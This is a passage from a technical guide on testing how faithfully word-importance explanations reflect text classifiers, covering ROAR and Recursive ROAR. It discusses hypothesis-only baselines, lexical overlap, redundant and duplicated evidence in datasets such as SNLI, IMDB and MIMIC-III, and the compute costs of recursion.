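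| QQP | First question | Second question | 90 | 39 | 11 to 51 |

For QNLI, the limits imply a fully masked baseline between 51% and 61%, so the question alone can't predict the label well. The limits for CB look similar, but the dataset has only 56 test pairs and its intact score varied greatly between training runs. On BoolQ, 62% of the answers belong to one class, so the score can drop by at most 18 points however well the question predicts the answer.

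The other ranges are too wide to show whether the second text predicts the label. A low average height can mean that it does, as on SNLI, or that random masking destroys the evidence quickly. On the first bAbI task, where the real available drop is 85 points, the same calculation gives only about 35, because the answer depends on one short sentence that random masking soon damages. On MultiNLI, hypothesis-only models scored between 52% and 56% in 2018, and RoBERTa would probably do at least as well, so its available drop is unlikely to be much more than 32 points. QQP has the widest range of the seven additional tasks, so a tester who uses it should measure the fully masked baseline directly.

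Madsen and colleagues instead used their fully masked results to check that the model could handle masked input. They expected it to score at least as well as guessing the majority class, reasoning that only text length remains. This standard is too low for paired tasks, where the second text also remains. A classifier that scored 40% on SNLI with the premise masked would pass, even though one that properly used the hypothesis would score about 70%. A better standard is the score of a classifier trained on the second text alone.

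### When the same word occurs in both texts

A second text can also distort the test by repeating words from the first. For example, every word of the hypothesis "A man is playing a guitar" also occurs in the premise "A man in a hat is playing a guitar on stage", and a classifier may have learned to treat such overlap as a sign of entailment. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy et al., 2019) calls this the lexical overlap heuristic. It fails when the same words in a different order mean something else, as in "The nurse called the driver" and "The driver called the nurse".

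Gururangan and colleagues found that in SNLI, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailed pairs, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, a classifier that answered "entailment" whenever it found complete overlap would be right on about 96% of those pairs. But complete overlap occurs in only about 3% of all pairs, so it cannot explain much of the performance on SNLI by itself. Partial overlap is more common and may matter more.

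Masking "guitar" in the premise destroys its match with "guitar" in the hypothesis, because a match requires both copies, whereas either copy is enough when a word is repeated within one text. However, "man", "is" and "playing" still match, and the retrained classifier may treat these as sufficient evidence of overlap. It may also learn that a mask in the premise often hides a word that appears in the hypothesis. Performance may then drop little even though "guitar" contributed to the original prediction.

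With the hypothesis "A man is playing a piano", masking "guitar" has a much larger effect, because the premise no longer shows which instrument the man is playing and the hypothesis doesn't supply that information. A removal test on the premise is therefore likely to be more sensitive to words that conflict with the hypothesis than to words that repeat it. Breaking results down by label would help reveal this difference, because in pooled results a flat curve for entailment could obscure a steep one for contradiction.

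An importance measure that covers only the premise also misses part of a match between the two texts. The classifier compares two copies of a word, but the ranking can include only the copy in the premise.

### Ways to reduce the problem

The option that takes the least computation is to calculate the importance measure for both texts but still mask only the premise. For gradients on RoBERTa, this adds hardly any computation and shows how much of the total importance falls on the hypothesis. But the available drop stays the same, and the test still doesn't measure whether the hypothesis words are ranked faithfully. This may be acceptable if the tester only wants to know whether the explanation ranks the premise words correctly, provided that they report the available drop and claim nothing about the hypothesis.

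Ranking and masking the words of both texts removes most of the limit. On SNLI, the fully masked baseline should fall towards 34%, although probably not all the way, because the masks still show the length of the hypothesis. The tester has to retrain a classifier with both texts masked to find out. The method also has other costs:

- The attention weights of the standard BiLSTM do not cover the second text, so the tester must leave attention out or change the classifier.
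- The results are no longer comparable with published ones that follow the older convention.
- In tasks such as BoolQ, a high-ranked question may disappear in the first round of masking, because it is much shorter than the passage. The remaining rounds would then measure performance on a task without a question.

For SNLI, the tester could also reverse the convention by masking the hypothesis and leaving the premise visible. Each caption received one hypothesis for each label, so the premise alone should give almost no information about the label. The available drop would then be close to the full 44 or 57 points, apart from the effect of hypothesis length. This tests only the ranking of the hypothesis words, but it would complement the usual test. It would not work for QQP or MRPC if both texts contain clues to the label.

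The tester could instead leave the convention unchanged and filter the data to keep only the hard pairs, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. On the SNLI test set, this would leave about 3,200 of the 9,824 pairs. Gururangan and colleagues warn that filtering can create new cues. If the filter removes the contradictions that contain "no", the word will remain mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and will predict those labels instead. Filtering also discards useful examples, such as pairs that require knowing that a dog is an animal. The researchers suggest balancing the cues across the labels rather than deleting every pair that contains one.

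Using the hard pairs only for testing would also make the available drop look too large. The filter selected these pairs because the hypothesis points to the wrong label, so a classifier that relies on the hypothesis will score below chance. The fastText classifier would score exactly 0%. Part of the drop would therefore come from misleading hypotheses rather than from missing premise words.

New data can avoid the problem from the start. *HypoNLI* (2020) suggests encouraging annotators to vary their wording, filtering with an adversarial model, or collecting the data in several rounds. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset of the last kind, with three rounds designed to be difficult for existing models. RoBERTa models trained only on this dataset scored as follows:

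| Round | Both texts | Hypothesis only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3 | 51.0 | 20.3 |
| 2 | 43.3 | 42.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 43.0 | 41.5 | 1.5 |

The hypotheses reveal much less about the label than those in SNLI, but in the second and third rounds the classifier hardly benefited from the premise. A removal test on that model would have had almost no room to show a drop in score, even though the dataset is better. A classifier can benefit from the cleaner data only if it makes good use of the premise, so the tester needs to compare the intact and hypothesis-only scores again after changing either the dataset or the model.

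## Find repeated and redundant evidence in the text

A dataset can pass both earlier checks and still give a flat removal curve. On IMDB, for example, the available drop is large for both models, but a long review may contain many words that each reveal its sentiment, so masking the most important one may change little. How to interpret a flat curve then depends on whether the original model relied on one of those words or could have predicted the label from any of them.

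### Two equally telling words

Consider again the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose that "great" and "liked" are equally good evidence of a positive review throughout the dataset, and that the other words are neutral. A classifier trained on such data could work in at least two ways. In case A, it uses only "great". In case B, it predicts a positive review if either word is present.

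The table gives invented probabilities for "positive" before and after the tester masks "great". At 0.50, the model has no evidence left.

| | Intact review | "Great" masked, original model | "Great" masked, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: the model uses only "great" | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Case B: the model accepts either word | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In case A, masking "great" removes the only word the original model used. The retrained model is trained on such reviews without "great", so it learns to use "liked" instead. In case B, the original model can already use "liked", so retraining makes no difference. Masking both words would bring every model in the table down to 0.50.

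A test without retraining therefore handles case A correctly if the model can cope with masked text. ROAR does not, and it would give the same flat result for a ranking that wrongly put "liked" first. In case B, both tests give flat results after the first word, and a ranking that started with "movie" would look just as good at that point.

Hooker and colleagues anticipated a version of case A. For algorithms that explicitly select which inputs to use, they advise masking the ignored inputs before retraining, so that the new model cannot switch to them. They consider deep networks free of this limitation. But a deep network may learn to ignore a word without an explicit selection step, and the tester would then have no list of ignored words to mask.

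Madsen and colleagues do not distinguish between the two cases. They reason that a model does not need redundant information, so a faithful importance measure would not highlight it. That is true of "liked" in case A, but in case B, leaving out "liked" would hide a word that the model can use.

### How importance scores divide the credit

In case B, the output is 0.95 when "great", "liked" or both are present, and 0.50 when neither is. Leave-one-out therefore gives each word a score of 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. Comprehensiveness for the top-ranked word is also 0, whichever word that is, yet masking both words lowers the output by 0.45.

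The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids these zeros. It starts with all the words masked, restores them one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much each word adds. Here only two orders matter:

- If "great" comes first, it adds 0.45 and "liked" adds 0.
- If "liked" comes first, it adds 0.45 and "great" adds 0.

Each word therefore gets (0.45 + 0) / 2 = 0.225, and the two values add up to the full 0.45.

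The next table compares cases A and B with an additive model. In that model, each word independently adds 0.225, so the output is 0.725 when only one word is visible.

| Score | Case A: only "great" counts | Case B: either is enough | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, "great" | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Leave-one-out, "liked" | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Comprehensiveness, top word | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 |
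| Shapley value, "great" | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Shapley value, "liked" | 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Drop with both words masked | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things. In case B, the leave-one-out score of 0 measures the effect of removing one word while the other stays. It is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the model does not use the word. Comprehensiveness is 0 when only one word is selected and rises to 0.45 when both are.

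The Shapley value correctly gives the two words equal scores of 0.225, which add up to the whole 0.45. However, each masking step in case B changes the output by either 0 or 0.45, never by 0.225. The Shapley values also cannot distinguish case B from the additive model. The rule "either word is enough" fully describes case B, but a list of separate word scores cannot express it.

Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute for long texts, because the number of word combinations doubles with each additional word. Madsen and colleagues left out SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, for this reason.

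### Redundancy in toy data and in images

Hooker and colleagues studied the problem on artificial data in which they knew the informative features. Each example has a hidden number z, and its label depends only on whether z is positive. The model receives 16 features of the form

xᵢ = aᵢz/10 + dᵢη + ε/10

where η and ε are random noise and aᵢ and dᵢ are constants. Only the first four features have a nonzero aᵢ, so only these four carry information about z. They are mutually redundant because they all carry the same number.

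Hooker and colleagues fitted a least-squares model and removed features in the correct order, a random order and the worst possible order, which left the four informative features until last. With retraining, as in ROAR, the worst order caused no loss of accuracy until 75% of the features were gone and removal reached the informative ones. ROAR therefore correctly showed that the ranking was bad. Without retraining, accuracy fell fairly quickly under the same ranking, which Hooker and colleagues regard as a false sign that the ranking was good.

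The formula suggests a different explanation for that fall. The other twelve features contain no information about z on their own, but they contain the noise η that also obscures z in the first four. A least-squares model can use them to subtract this noise, so removing them harms predictions that did depend on them. On this reading, the test without retraining correctly identified the features the model used, while ROAR identified the features a retrained model needs to predict well. The two tests differ in the same way in case A.

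If four features carry the same information, accuracy may not drop until all four are removed, so a correct ranking could look useless after the first three removals. Hooker and colleagues therefore recommend testing at many levels of removal and looking for a sharp fall in accuracy. The fall is probably harder to see in text, because reviews run out of evidence at different levels and averaging over a dataset smooths out the individual drops.

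An early computer vision experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows how much redundancy real data can contain. Networks retrained on ImageNet with a tenth of the pixels reached 63.53% accuracy, about 83% of the original 76.68%. The researchers suggest that correlations between pixels are one reason.

On these images, gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings. Redundancy could explain some of that result, so the result does not prove that the rankings were unfaithful. But SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient estimates, far outperformed random rankings on the same images, so ROAR can still produce a clear positive result when the data are heavily redundant.

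### Copied text in clinical notes

Clinicians often start a new note by copying an old one and updating it. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) measured duplicated text in 104 million notes from one American health system. The study counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record.

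Three other papers measured repetition in MIMIC-III, the source of the Diabetes and Anemia datasets. *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (Searle, Ibrahim et al., 2021) compared successive notes of the same type from one hospital stay. *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks* (Landi, Alleva et al., 2023) combined MIMIC-III with notes from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and removed repeated sentences. *Identifying and characterizing highly similar notes in big clinical note datasets* (Gabriel, Kuo et al., 2018) looked for whole notes that were nearly identical.

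| Source | Notes | Type of repetition | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinkamp and colleagues | Penn Medicine, 2015–2020 | Ten-word runs from the patient's earlier text | 50.1% of words |
| Searle and colleagues | MIMIC-III | Overlap with the previous note of the same type | 43% on average |
| Landi and colleagues | MIMIC-III and Mount Sinai | Sentences repeated within one note | 0.52% of tokens |
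| Landi and colleagues | MIMIC-III and Mount Sinai | Sentences repeated within or between notes | 41.05% of tokens |
| Gabriel and colleagues | MIMIC-III | Notes nearly identical to another note | 15% of notes |

These averages combine types of note with very different levels of redundancy. Searle and colleagues found an overlap of 0.12% in one category of nursing report and 97% to 98% in admission notes by resident physicians. Steinkamp and colleagues found that the duplicated share grew from 33.0% for notes written in 2015 to 54.2% for those written in 2020. Part of this growth may be an artefact, because their collection starts in 2015, so text copied from older notes would go undetected.

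The two figures from Landi and colleagues matter most for a removal test. Nearly all the verbatim copying occurs between notes, so its effect depends on what the tester treats as one text. *Finding Potential Adverse Events in the Unstructured Text* joined all the MIMIC-III notes from each hospital stay into one document and found duplicated paragraphs, sentences and lists. A statement such as "history of type 2 diabetes" may occur in every daily note in such a document. If the tester masks only some copies, a retrained classifier can probably use the others.

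Each Diabetes or Anemia record is a single discharge summary, which Jain and Wallace selected from MIMIC-III. Verbatim copying within a summary is probably rare, but a summary can state the same fact in different ways. *Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Transformer Model for Explainable ICD Coding* (2022) lists typical sections of a MIMIC-III summary, including past medical history, discharge medications and discharge diagnosis. A diabetic patient's summary could plausibly mention "diabetes" in the history, "insulin" among the medications and "diabetes" again in the diagnosis, so masking one of these words would leave the other two.

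Madsen and colleagues describe both hospital datasets as highly redundant but give no count of repeated facts. Their evidence for Diabetes is indirect: gradients were faithful there under Recursive ROAR but not under ROAR.

RoBERTa's 512-token limit can also change the redundancy, because it cuts off more than three quarters of an average hospital record. Discharge diagnoses often come late in the summary, so the ICD coding paper moved them to the beginning to keep them from being cut off in long texts. Without this step, RoBERTa's input might contain "diabetes" only in the history, while the BiLSTM's input contains it in both the history and the diagnoses. The same importance measure could then look more faithful on RoBERTa only because its input contained fewer copies of the evidence. A tester can check this by training the BiLSTM on the same shortened texts.

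It is also unclear how closely models follow case B when text repeats word for word. *“Note Bloat” impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks* reports that adding duplicate notes could turn a model's correct predictions into wrong ones, whereas extra copies would change nothing if one were always enough. The number of copies evidently affected those models, so masking one copy might lower the output somewhat even with others still visible.

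### Many sentiment words in one review

Madsen and colleagues note that on IMDB a single word often reveals the sentiment and that each review probably contains many such words, though they did not count them. As a simplified case, suppose a review contains k such words, any one of which is enough for a correct prediction. If the random baseline masks a share p of all words, the chance that at least one of the k words survives is about 1 − pᵏ.

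| Telling words in each review | 10% masked | 50% masked | 90% masked | Average over the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 75% | 19% | 67% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 65% | 91% |

If a review contains five telling words, random masking barely reduces the classifier's performance until well over half the words are masked. The effect of redundancy on the test then depends on how many of the five the importance measure finds. If it ranks them all near the top, the tester masks all five at the 10% level, which is 18 words in an average review. The measure's curve then drops at once while the random curve stays high, so redundancy widens the gap between them.

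A measure that ranks only one of the five words highly and places the other four at random looks almost useless, because at 50% masking about 94% of reviews would still contain a telling word, compared with 97% under random masking. In case A, this could happen even if the ranking were perfectly faithful, because the original model used only one of the five words. Redundancy can therefore push the result in either direction, although the textbook warning covers only the flat curve.

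### Duplicates shared by training and test sets

Evidence can also repeat across texts. If the training set contains a near-duplicate of a test review, a classifier can predict the review's label from the memorised duplicate without relying on sentiment words.

Such overlap occurs even in established benchmarks. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined the UCR archive, which contains 128 datasets of time series rather than text. In 17 of them, at least one test item was identical to a training item, and in one dataset 37% of test items were. Gabriel and colleagues warn that clinical notes held back for testing may have copies in the training data, which would make a model look more accurate than it is.

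Some evidence from text suggests that duplicates raise scores. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) tested GPT-3 on 100 reading-comprehension items that required filling in a missing name or phrase. GPT-3 scored 84% on the 50 items with near-duplicates in a news collection in its training data, and 70% on the 50 without. This seven-item difference could be due to chance. The leak was also unusually direct, because many of the duplicates contained the missing answer.

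No removal test in these works isolates the effect of duplicates, but ROAR's procedure suggests how duplicates would distort such a test. A classifier that has memorised a text can recognise it from any distinctive words left unmasked, such as an actor's name, so masking "great" and "liked" would reduce its accuracy only slightly.

ROAR may also put the importance measure at a disadvantage relative to random masking. If two identical reviews have the same label, an importance measure will normally rank their words identically, so the reviews remain identical after masking. Random masking usually hides different words in each copy. At 50% masking, only about a quarter of the positions would be visible in both. The retrained classifier could therefore match the copies more easily under importance-based masking, which would narrow or even reverse the gap between the explanation and random curves.

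### How to detect redundancy

To find copied passages, the tester can slide a ten-word window through each text and mark every sequence that has already occurred, as Steinkamp and colleagues did. This method is simple and produces few accidental matches, but it misses copies in which someone changed a word every few words.

For near-identical texts, Gabriel and colleagues broke each note into overlapping runs of four words and calculated the Jaccard similarity:

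J = runs found in both notes / different runs found in either note

Comparing every pair of about two million notes would take far too long, so the software uses MinHash. It numbers all the runs in random order and keeps the lowest number in each note. The probability that two notes have the same lowest number equals their similarity, J, so repeating this with many numberings lets the software estimate J from short lists of numbers. It then compares in full only the pairs whose lists partly match. Processing all the notes took roughly 40 hours.

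Gabriel and colleagues tried thresholds from J = 0.4 to J = 1. The 15% of MIMIC-III notes in the table above comes from a threshold of 0.7, which can be too strict for short texts. If "enjoyed" replaces "liked" in the eight-word film review, the two versions share three of seven distinct runs, so J is 0.43. The search can also miss pairs above the threshold. At 0.7, it found all 34 known pairs in the MIMIC-III sample but only 105 of 278 in notes from the researchers' own hospital.

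Counting shared words without regard to order is riskier because it can match texts with opposite sentiments. In *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021), the training text "good movie" received the maximum similarity score of 100 with a test sentence that called something "still not a good movie". The tester should therefore read a sample of the matches before removing anything.

A tester can measure the effect of duplicates across the split as *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (2024) did, by removing every training post that matches a test post, retraining, and comparing the old and new scores on the same test set. Clinical datasets also need a split by patient. Gabriel and colleagues inspected 100 pairs of similar notes from their hospital and found that 86 pairs concerned the same patient.

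None of these searches will connect "great" with "liked", or "diabetes" with "insulin". Clinicians also restate information from one section in a different format in another, according to *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings*. The tester can find this kind of redundancy only through its effect on a classifier, and three checks are practical:

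- Compare the random curve with the fully masked baseline. If most of the available drop remains at 50% masking, the evidence is probably spread over several places. On the first bAbI task, by contrast, RoBERTa's random curve fell quickly because the answer depends on one short sentence.
- Train one classifier on the first half of each text and another on the second half. If both score nearly as well as a classifier trained on whole texts, many texts must contain enough evidence in each half.
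- Mask two highly ranked words separately and then together, using a model that can handle masks. In case B, the separate drops are 0 and 0, but the joint drop is 0.45. In case A, the drop for "great" alone already equals the joint drop.

The random curve may also fall slowly because the classifier adds up many weak clues, none of which is enough by itself, so losing a few has little effect. The joint masking check can help distinguish this from case B, because in an additive model the drops from masking clues separately add up to the drop from masking them together.

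Removing verbatim copies before training is often feasible. *“Note Bloat”* found that it usually did little harm to performance on four clinical prediction tasks and sometimes improved it. But Searle and colleagues point out that repetition may be informative, since a symptom that appears in every daily note may have persisted throughout the stay. A model trained on the cleaned notes may also use different evidence from one trained on the original notes, so the test result applies only to the model tested. Cleaning is not an option for sentiment words, because deleting all but one of them would leave a different review.

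## Recompute the explanation after each removal

Plain ROAR ranks the words of a text only once, using the model trained on intact data, and follows that ranking at every level of masking. But retraining can make the classifier rely on different evidence, which the first model's ranking can't reflect. Recursive ROAR therefore ranks the words again with the latest model after every round of masking.

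### The procedure

1. Train a classifier on the intact data and measure its performance.
2. Use this classifier to compute the importance measure for every text, in the training set as well as the test set. Mask the top 10% of words in each text.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked training texts and measure its performance on the masked test texts.
4. Compute the importance measure again, this time with the new classifier on the masked texts. Keep the existing masks and add the highest-ranked visible words until the masks cover 20% of the original text.
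5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, adding 10% each time, until the masks cover the whole text.
6. Run the whole chain with several random seeds and compare the resulting curve with the random baseline.

Recursion is a single setting in the documentation for the researchers' code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Measuring if attention is explanation with ROAR*. To mask 50% of the words, plain ROAR uses the ranking from the model trained with no words masked. With recursion on and steps of 10%, it uses the ranking from the model trained with 40% masked. Both tests use the same model's ranking to mask the first 10%, so their results can differ only from 20% onwards.

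The percentages refer to the original length of the text, so each round masks about the same number of words. The tester should leave existing masks out of the new ranking, because a retrained classifier may react to them, and a gradient could then give them high scores.

The random baseline needs no recursion, because masking 10% of the words at random and then another 10% produces the same kind of text as masking 20% at once. The same random curve can therefore be used for both tests.

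### The second cue in the film review

In case A of the previous section, the classifier uses only "great", although "liked" is equally good evidence. A faithful importance measure ranks "great" first, and the other nine tokens tie at zero. Suppose the tie-break puts "movie" second.

| Share masked | Plain ROAR | Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The movie is great. I really liked it. | The movie is great. I really liked it. |
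| 10% | The movie is ____. I really liked it. | The movie is ____. I really liked it. |
| 20% | The ____ is ____. I really liked it. | The movie is ____. I really ____ it. |

After the first round, the retrained classifier has learned to use "liked". Plain ROAR still follows the old ranking, so it masks "movie" and leaves "liked" in place, which is enough for the classifier to predict the label. Recursive ROAR explains the retrained classifier, ranks "liked" first and masks it.

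The table shows the effect on a whole curve for an imaginary dataset in which every review has ten tokens and exactly two interchangeable cues. The effect is measured as the share of reviews in which at least one cue is still visible. We assume that plain ROAR orders the nine unused tokens at random and that the recomputed ranking always puts the second cue first.

| Share masked | Random masking | Plain ROAR | Recursive ROAR |
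|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 98% | 89% | 0% |
| 50% | 78% | 56% | 0% |
| 80% | 38% | 22% | 0% |

Plain ROAR shows a gap here because it always masks one of the two cues at the start, but it misses most of the gap that a correct explanation could produce. The gap shrinks further in longer texts with more cues, where variation between training runs can easily hide it.

### Validation on synthetic data

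A real dataset can't show whether the recursive curve is the right one, since nobody knows the correct ranking. Madsen and colleagues therefore also ran both tests on synthetic data, with the weights of a linear model as the explanation. The output of a linear model is

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

so raising feature i by one unit changes the output by exactly wᵢ. As long as the features vary on a similar scale, ranking them by the size of their weights describes the model accurately. If a test rates this ranking poorly, the fault is probably in the test.

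The recursive curve matched the curve for the known correct order, and the plain ROAR curve did not. Plain ROAR can go wrong when two features are exact copies of each other. A linear model can put all the pair's weight on one copy without changing its predictions. The unused copy then ranks at the bottom, alongside pure noise, so plain ROAR removes it last. If the tester removes the first copy and retrains the model, the weight moves to the second copy, and a new ranking puts that copy first.

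This is good evidence that recomputation works as intended, but it covers an easy case. A linear model's weights explain it exactly, whereas gradients and attention explain a neural network only approximately at best. The model may also use features that carry no information about the label, as in the toy data of Hooker and colleagues.

### Diabetes records under both tests

On real text, recursion changed the results most clearly for the Diabetes dataset, where Madsen and colleagues directly compared the tests with and without recursion. For both the BiLSTM and RoBERTa, gradients and input times gradient counted as faithful only with recursion. The same was true of integrated gradients for RoBERTa.

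Under plain ROAR, a tester would have had to record all five of these results as "unknown". Performance on Diabetes could have fallen by more than 30 points for both models, so redundancy is the most likely cause.

However, the five results are not independent confirmations, because they come from one dataset and all three measures start from the same gradient. The gap between a plain and a recursive curve also combines the effect of redundancy with the effect of an outdated ranking. A gradient computed on the intact text may be a poor guide once half the words are missing, so recomputing it would improve the ranking even if no fact occurred twice.

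### Smaller steps catch more redundant evidence

Within a single step, Recursive ROAR has the same weakness as plain ROAR, because all the words masked in that step come from one ranking. Suppose a text has five interchangeable cues and each newly trained classifier uses only one of them. The first step masks that cue, along with other words the classifier did not use. The next classifier uses a second cue. Removing all five cues therefore takes about five steps, however many words each step masks.

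With steps of 10%, performance may therefore stay high until half the text is gone. With steps of one word, all five cues could be gone after five words, about 1% of a 512-token input. The difference largely disappears if the classifier uses all five cues at once and the importance measure ranks them all near the top, because a single 10% step then masks them all.

Madsen and colleagues tested this by masking ten tokens one at a time, retraining the model and recomputing the explanation after each, and comparing the result with masking 10% of the tokens in a single step. The figures below are for RoBERTa. The last column is the loss in performance divided by the available drop, calculated from the rounded scores given earlier.

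| Dataset and measure | Masking | Performance | Share of available drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, integrated gradients | About 51 tokens in one step | 65% | 35% |
| Diabetes, integrated gradients | 10 tokens, one at a time | 55% | 68% |
| bAbI 3, gradient | About 30 tokens in one step | 65% | 25% |
| bAbI 3, gradient | 10 tokens, one at a time | 30% | 81% |

On Diabetes, masking ten tokens chosen one at a time lowered performance about twice as much as masking 51 chosen together. On bAbI 3, choosing tokens one at a time lowered performance more than three times as much with a third as many masked. The score after masking 10% of the tokens in one step can therefore seriously understate how well an importance measure can find important tokens.

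The bAbI 3 result is harder to attribute to redundancy. The bAbI 3 questions depend on three supporting sentences, so hiding one should often make the answer unrecoverable. The story may contain other clues that help a retrained model guess, or the gradient may have ranked the 11th to 30th tokens badly. The study's results fit either explanation, because masking in small steps helps with both problems.

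Percentage steps also remove more tokens at a time in longer texts, where redundancy is likely to be worse. The same percentage step can therefore make the test much stricter for one dataset than for another. According to Ecosyste.ms, the researchers' code lets the tester set the amount of masking as either a percentage or a number of tokens.

Masking one token at a time is rarely practical, because a 512-token input and five seeds would require 2,560 training runs for one importance measure. Doubling the number of masked tokens at each step requires fewer runs, with masks covering 1, 2, 4, 8 and eventually 256 tokens before the final step to 512. This gives nine partly masked levels, the same number as steps of 10%, and puts the smallest steps at the beginning, where masking by a good ranking should lower performance the most. The random baseline has to use the same levels, and the horizontal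 axis should still show the share of words masked. Nobody appears to have tested such a schedule on text.

### What recursion costs

With steps of 10%, recursion doesn't increase the number of training runs, which stays at 45 for each importance measure, plus five for the intact text. The fully masked baseline is the same for every measure because the order of masking doesn't matter when every word is masked.

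The total is still large for a broad comparison. Madsen and colleagues used eight datasets, with four importance measures for the BiLSTM and three for RoBERTa. Adding a random baseline for each model gives nine curves per dataset. Across all eight datasets, that takes 3,240 training runs on partly masked text, not counting any plain ROAR runs for comparison.

Recursion increases the waiting time. In plain ROAR, every masked dataset depends only on the intact model, so the tester can train all the levels at the same time. In Recursive ROAR, each level needs the finished model from the level before, so the code documentation requires a level's reference model to exist before the run starts. If one training run takes an hour and there are enough machines, plain ROAR takes about two hours, one for the intact model and one for everything else. Recursive ROAR takes ten, because only runs for different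 seeds and measures can happen in parallel.

Recursive ROAR also requires more computation for explanations. Plain ROAR explains each text once per seed, whereas Recursive ROAR explains it nine times, once for the intact text and once at each of the eight levels from 10% to 80%. The table shows the effect for an average IMDB review of 181 tokens.

| Importance measure | Plain ROAR | Recursive ROAR |
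|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 gradient | 9 gradients |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 50 gradients | 450 gradients |
| Leave-one-out | 181 extra predictions | About 980 extra predictions |

The computation for leave-one-out grows by less than a factor of nine because fewer words remain visible in each round. The tester also has to recompute explanations for the training texts, since the next classifier learns from them. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their test suits only importance measures that need little computation. This is a serious restriction because it excludes Shapley values, which might handle redundancy better.

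A tester with a limited budget can reasonably run the gradient first, with all five seeds, because its explanations add little computation to training. If the gradient's recursive curve stays close to the random one, it makes sense to revisit the earlier checks on length and the second text before paying for integrated gradients.

### One explanation or a series of them

A user of a classifier normally sees one heat map, computed from the deployed model on the intact text. Recursive ROAR uses that heat map only to choose the first 10% of words to mask. Every later point on the curve depends on explanations computed from retrained models on partly masked texts, so a critic can object that the test evaluates explanations users will never see.

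Case B gives the objection some support. The classifier in that case accepts either "great" or "liked", so leave-one-out gives every word in the intact review a score of 0, and the user sees a blank heat map. Recursive ROAR, masking one word at a time, begins with arbitrary words. Once it masks "great" or "liked" by chance, the other word scores 0.45 and is masked next. On average, both cues are gone after 4.7 of the ten words are masked, compared with 7.3 under random masking. The curve therefore falls clearly below the random one, and leave-one-out passes the test even though its heat map gave the user no information.

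Recursion can also make a weak measure look strong. The measure is recomputed nine times, each time on the latest model, so even if it is only slightly better than random in each round, the losses in performance add up. A large gap at 60% masking may therefore come from many mediocre rankings rather than one good one.

Plain ROAR does not avoid the problem, though, because it uses retrained models to evaluate a heat map made for the user's original model. Recursive ROAR makes a fairer comparison, since each round tests whether hiding the words that one model reportedly relied on makes the task harder for the next. This is a reasonable way to judge how well an importance measure suits a type of model on a given task.

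Madsen and colleagues accept that their test, like plain ROAR, assesses an architecture rather than a particular trained model. A tester who also wants to know about the original ranking should report the plain ROAR curve next to the recursive one:

- If both curves fall well below the random one, the original ranking was informative beyond its first few words.
- If only the recursive curve falls, the measure can find important words when the tester asks again, but the original heat map probably left out evidence that could replace its top-ranked words.
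- If neither falls, redundancy is a less convincing excuse than before, especially if the tester used small steps. Length, a revealing second text or a poor importance measure could still be responsible.

The 10% point is worth reporting separately because it is the only point on the recursive curve that uses the original explanation alone.

### Criticism and later use

The most direct criticism of retraining comes from the same research group, in Madsen and colleagues' paper on masked fine-tuning. They object that retraining takes a lot of computation, that it measures a substitute instead of the deployed model, and that it can leak labels, letting the retrained classifier infer the correct label from the pattern of masks. They add that researchers using earlier tests based on ROAR assumed, without checking, that retraining makes masked text in-distribution for the model.

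Their newer test doesn't retrain the model, but it keeps the recursion. It masks a share of the words, explains the masked text with the same model, and repeats this with more words masked until none are left. They argue that redundancy would otherwise interfere. This argument is weaker for a fixed model, which can't switch to evidence it never learned to use. Recomputation still helps in case B, and a model trained on randomly masked texts has probably learned to use either word.

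The same paper says Recursive ROAR solved the problem of confusing redundancy with unfaithfulness. The step-size results suggest a more cautious reading, since RoBERTa kept most of its available performance with a 10% step on both datasets in the table above. Recursion reduces the confusion, but how much depends on the step size and the importance measure.

Recent removal tests on language models mostly use a single ranking. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) tests explanations of generated text by blocking the model's attention to selected tokens, in an order set by one overall score per token. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which covers models that process images and text, also removes groups of tokens in a fixed order. It adjusts the curve so that it cannot rise after falling, which would hide any recovery later in the test.

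Two papers from 2026 are closer to ordinary text classification. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) explains a classifier that detects dementia from language. It masks the selected high-scoring tokens together, then measures the change in the predicted probability. If a patient's speech contained several independent signs of dementia and the selection missed one, the probability might hardly change. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) applies deletion to classification with models that generate text from left to right. It uses 20 steps of 5% and records how often the predicted class flips, but its definition of the test doesn't mention recomputing the explanation between steps.

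A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats Recursive ROAR on newer language models. The compute needed to retrain models of that size is an obvious obstacle. Compute is a weaker reason for not recomputing the explanation, since a fixed model needs only one more explanation per text at each step, and a gradient explanation takes little compute.

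## Check what retraining learns from the masks

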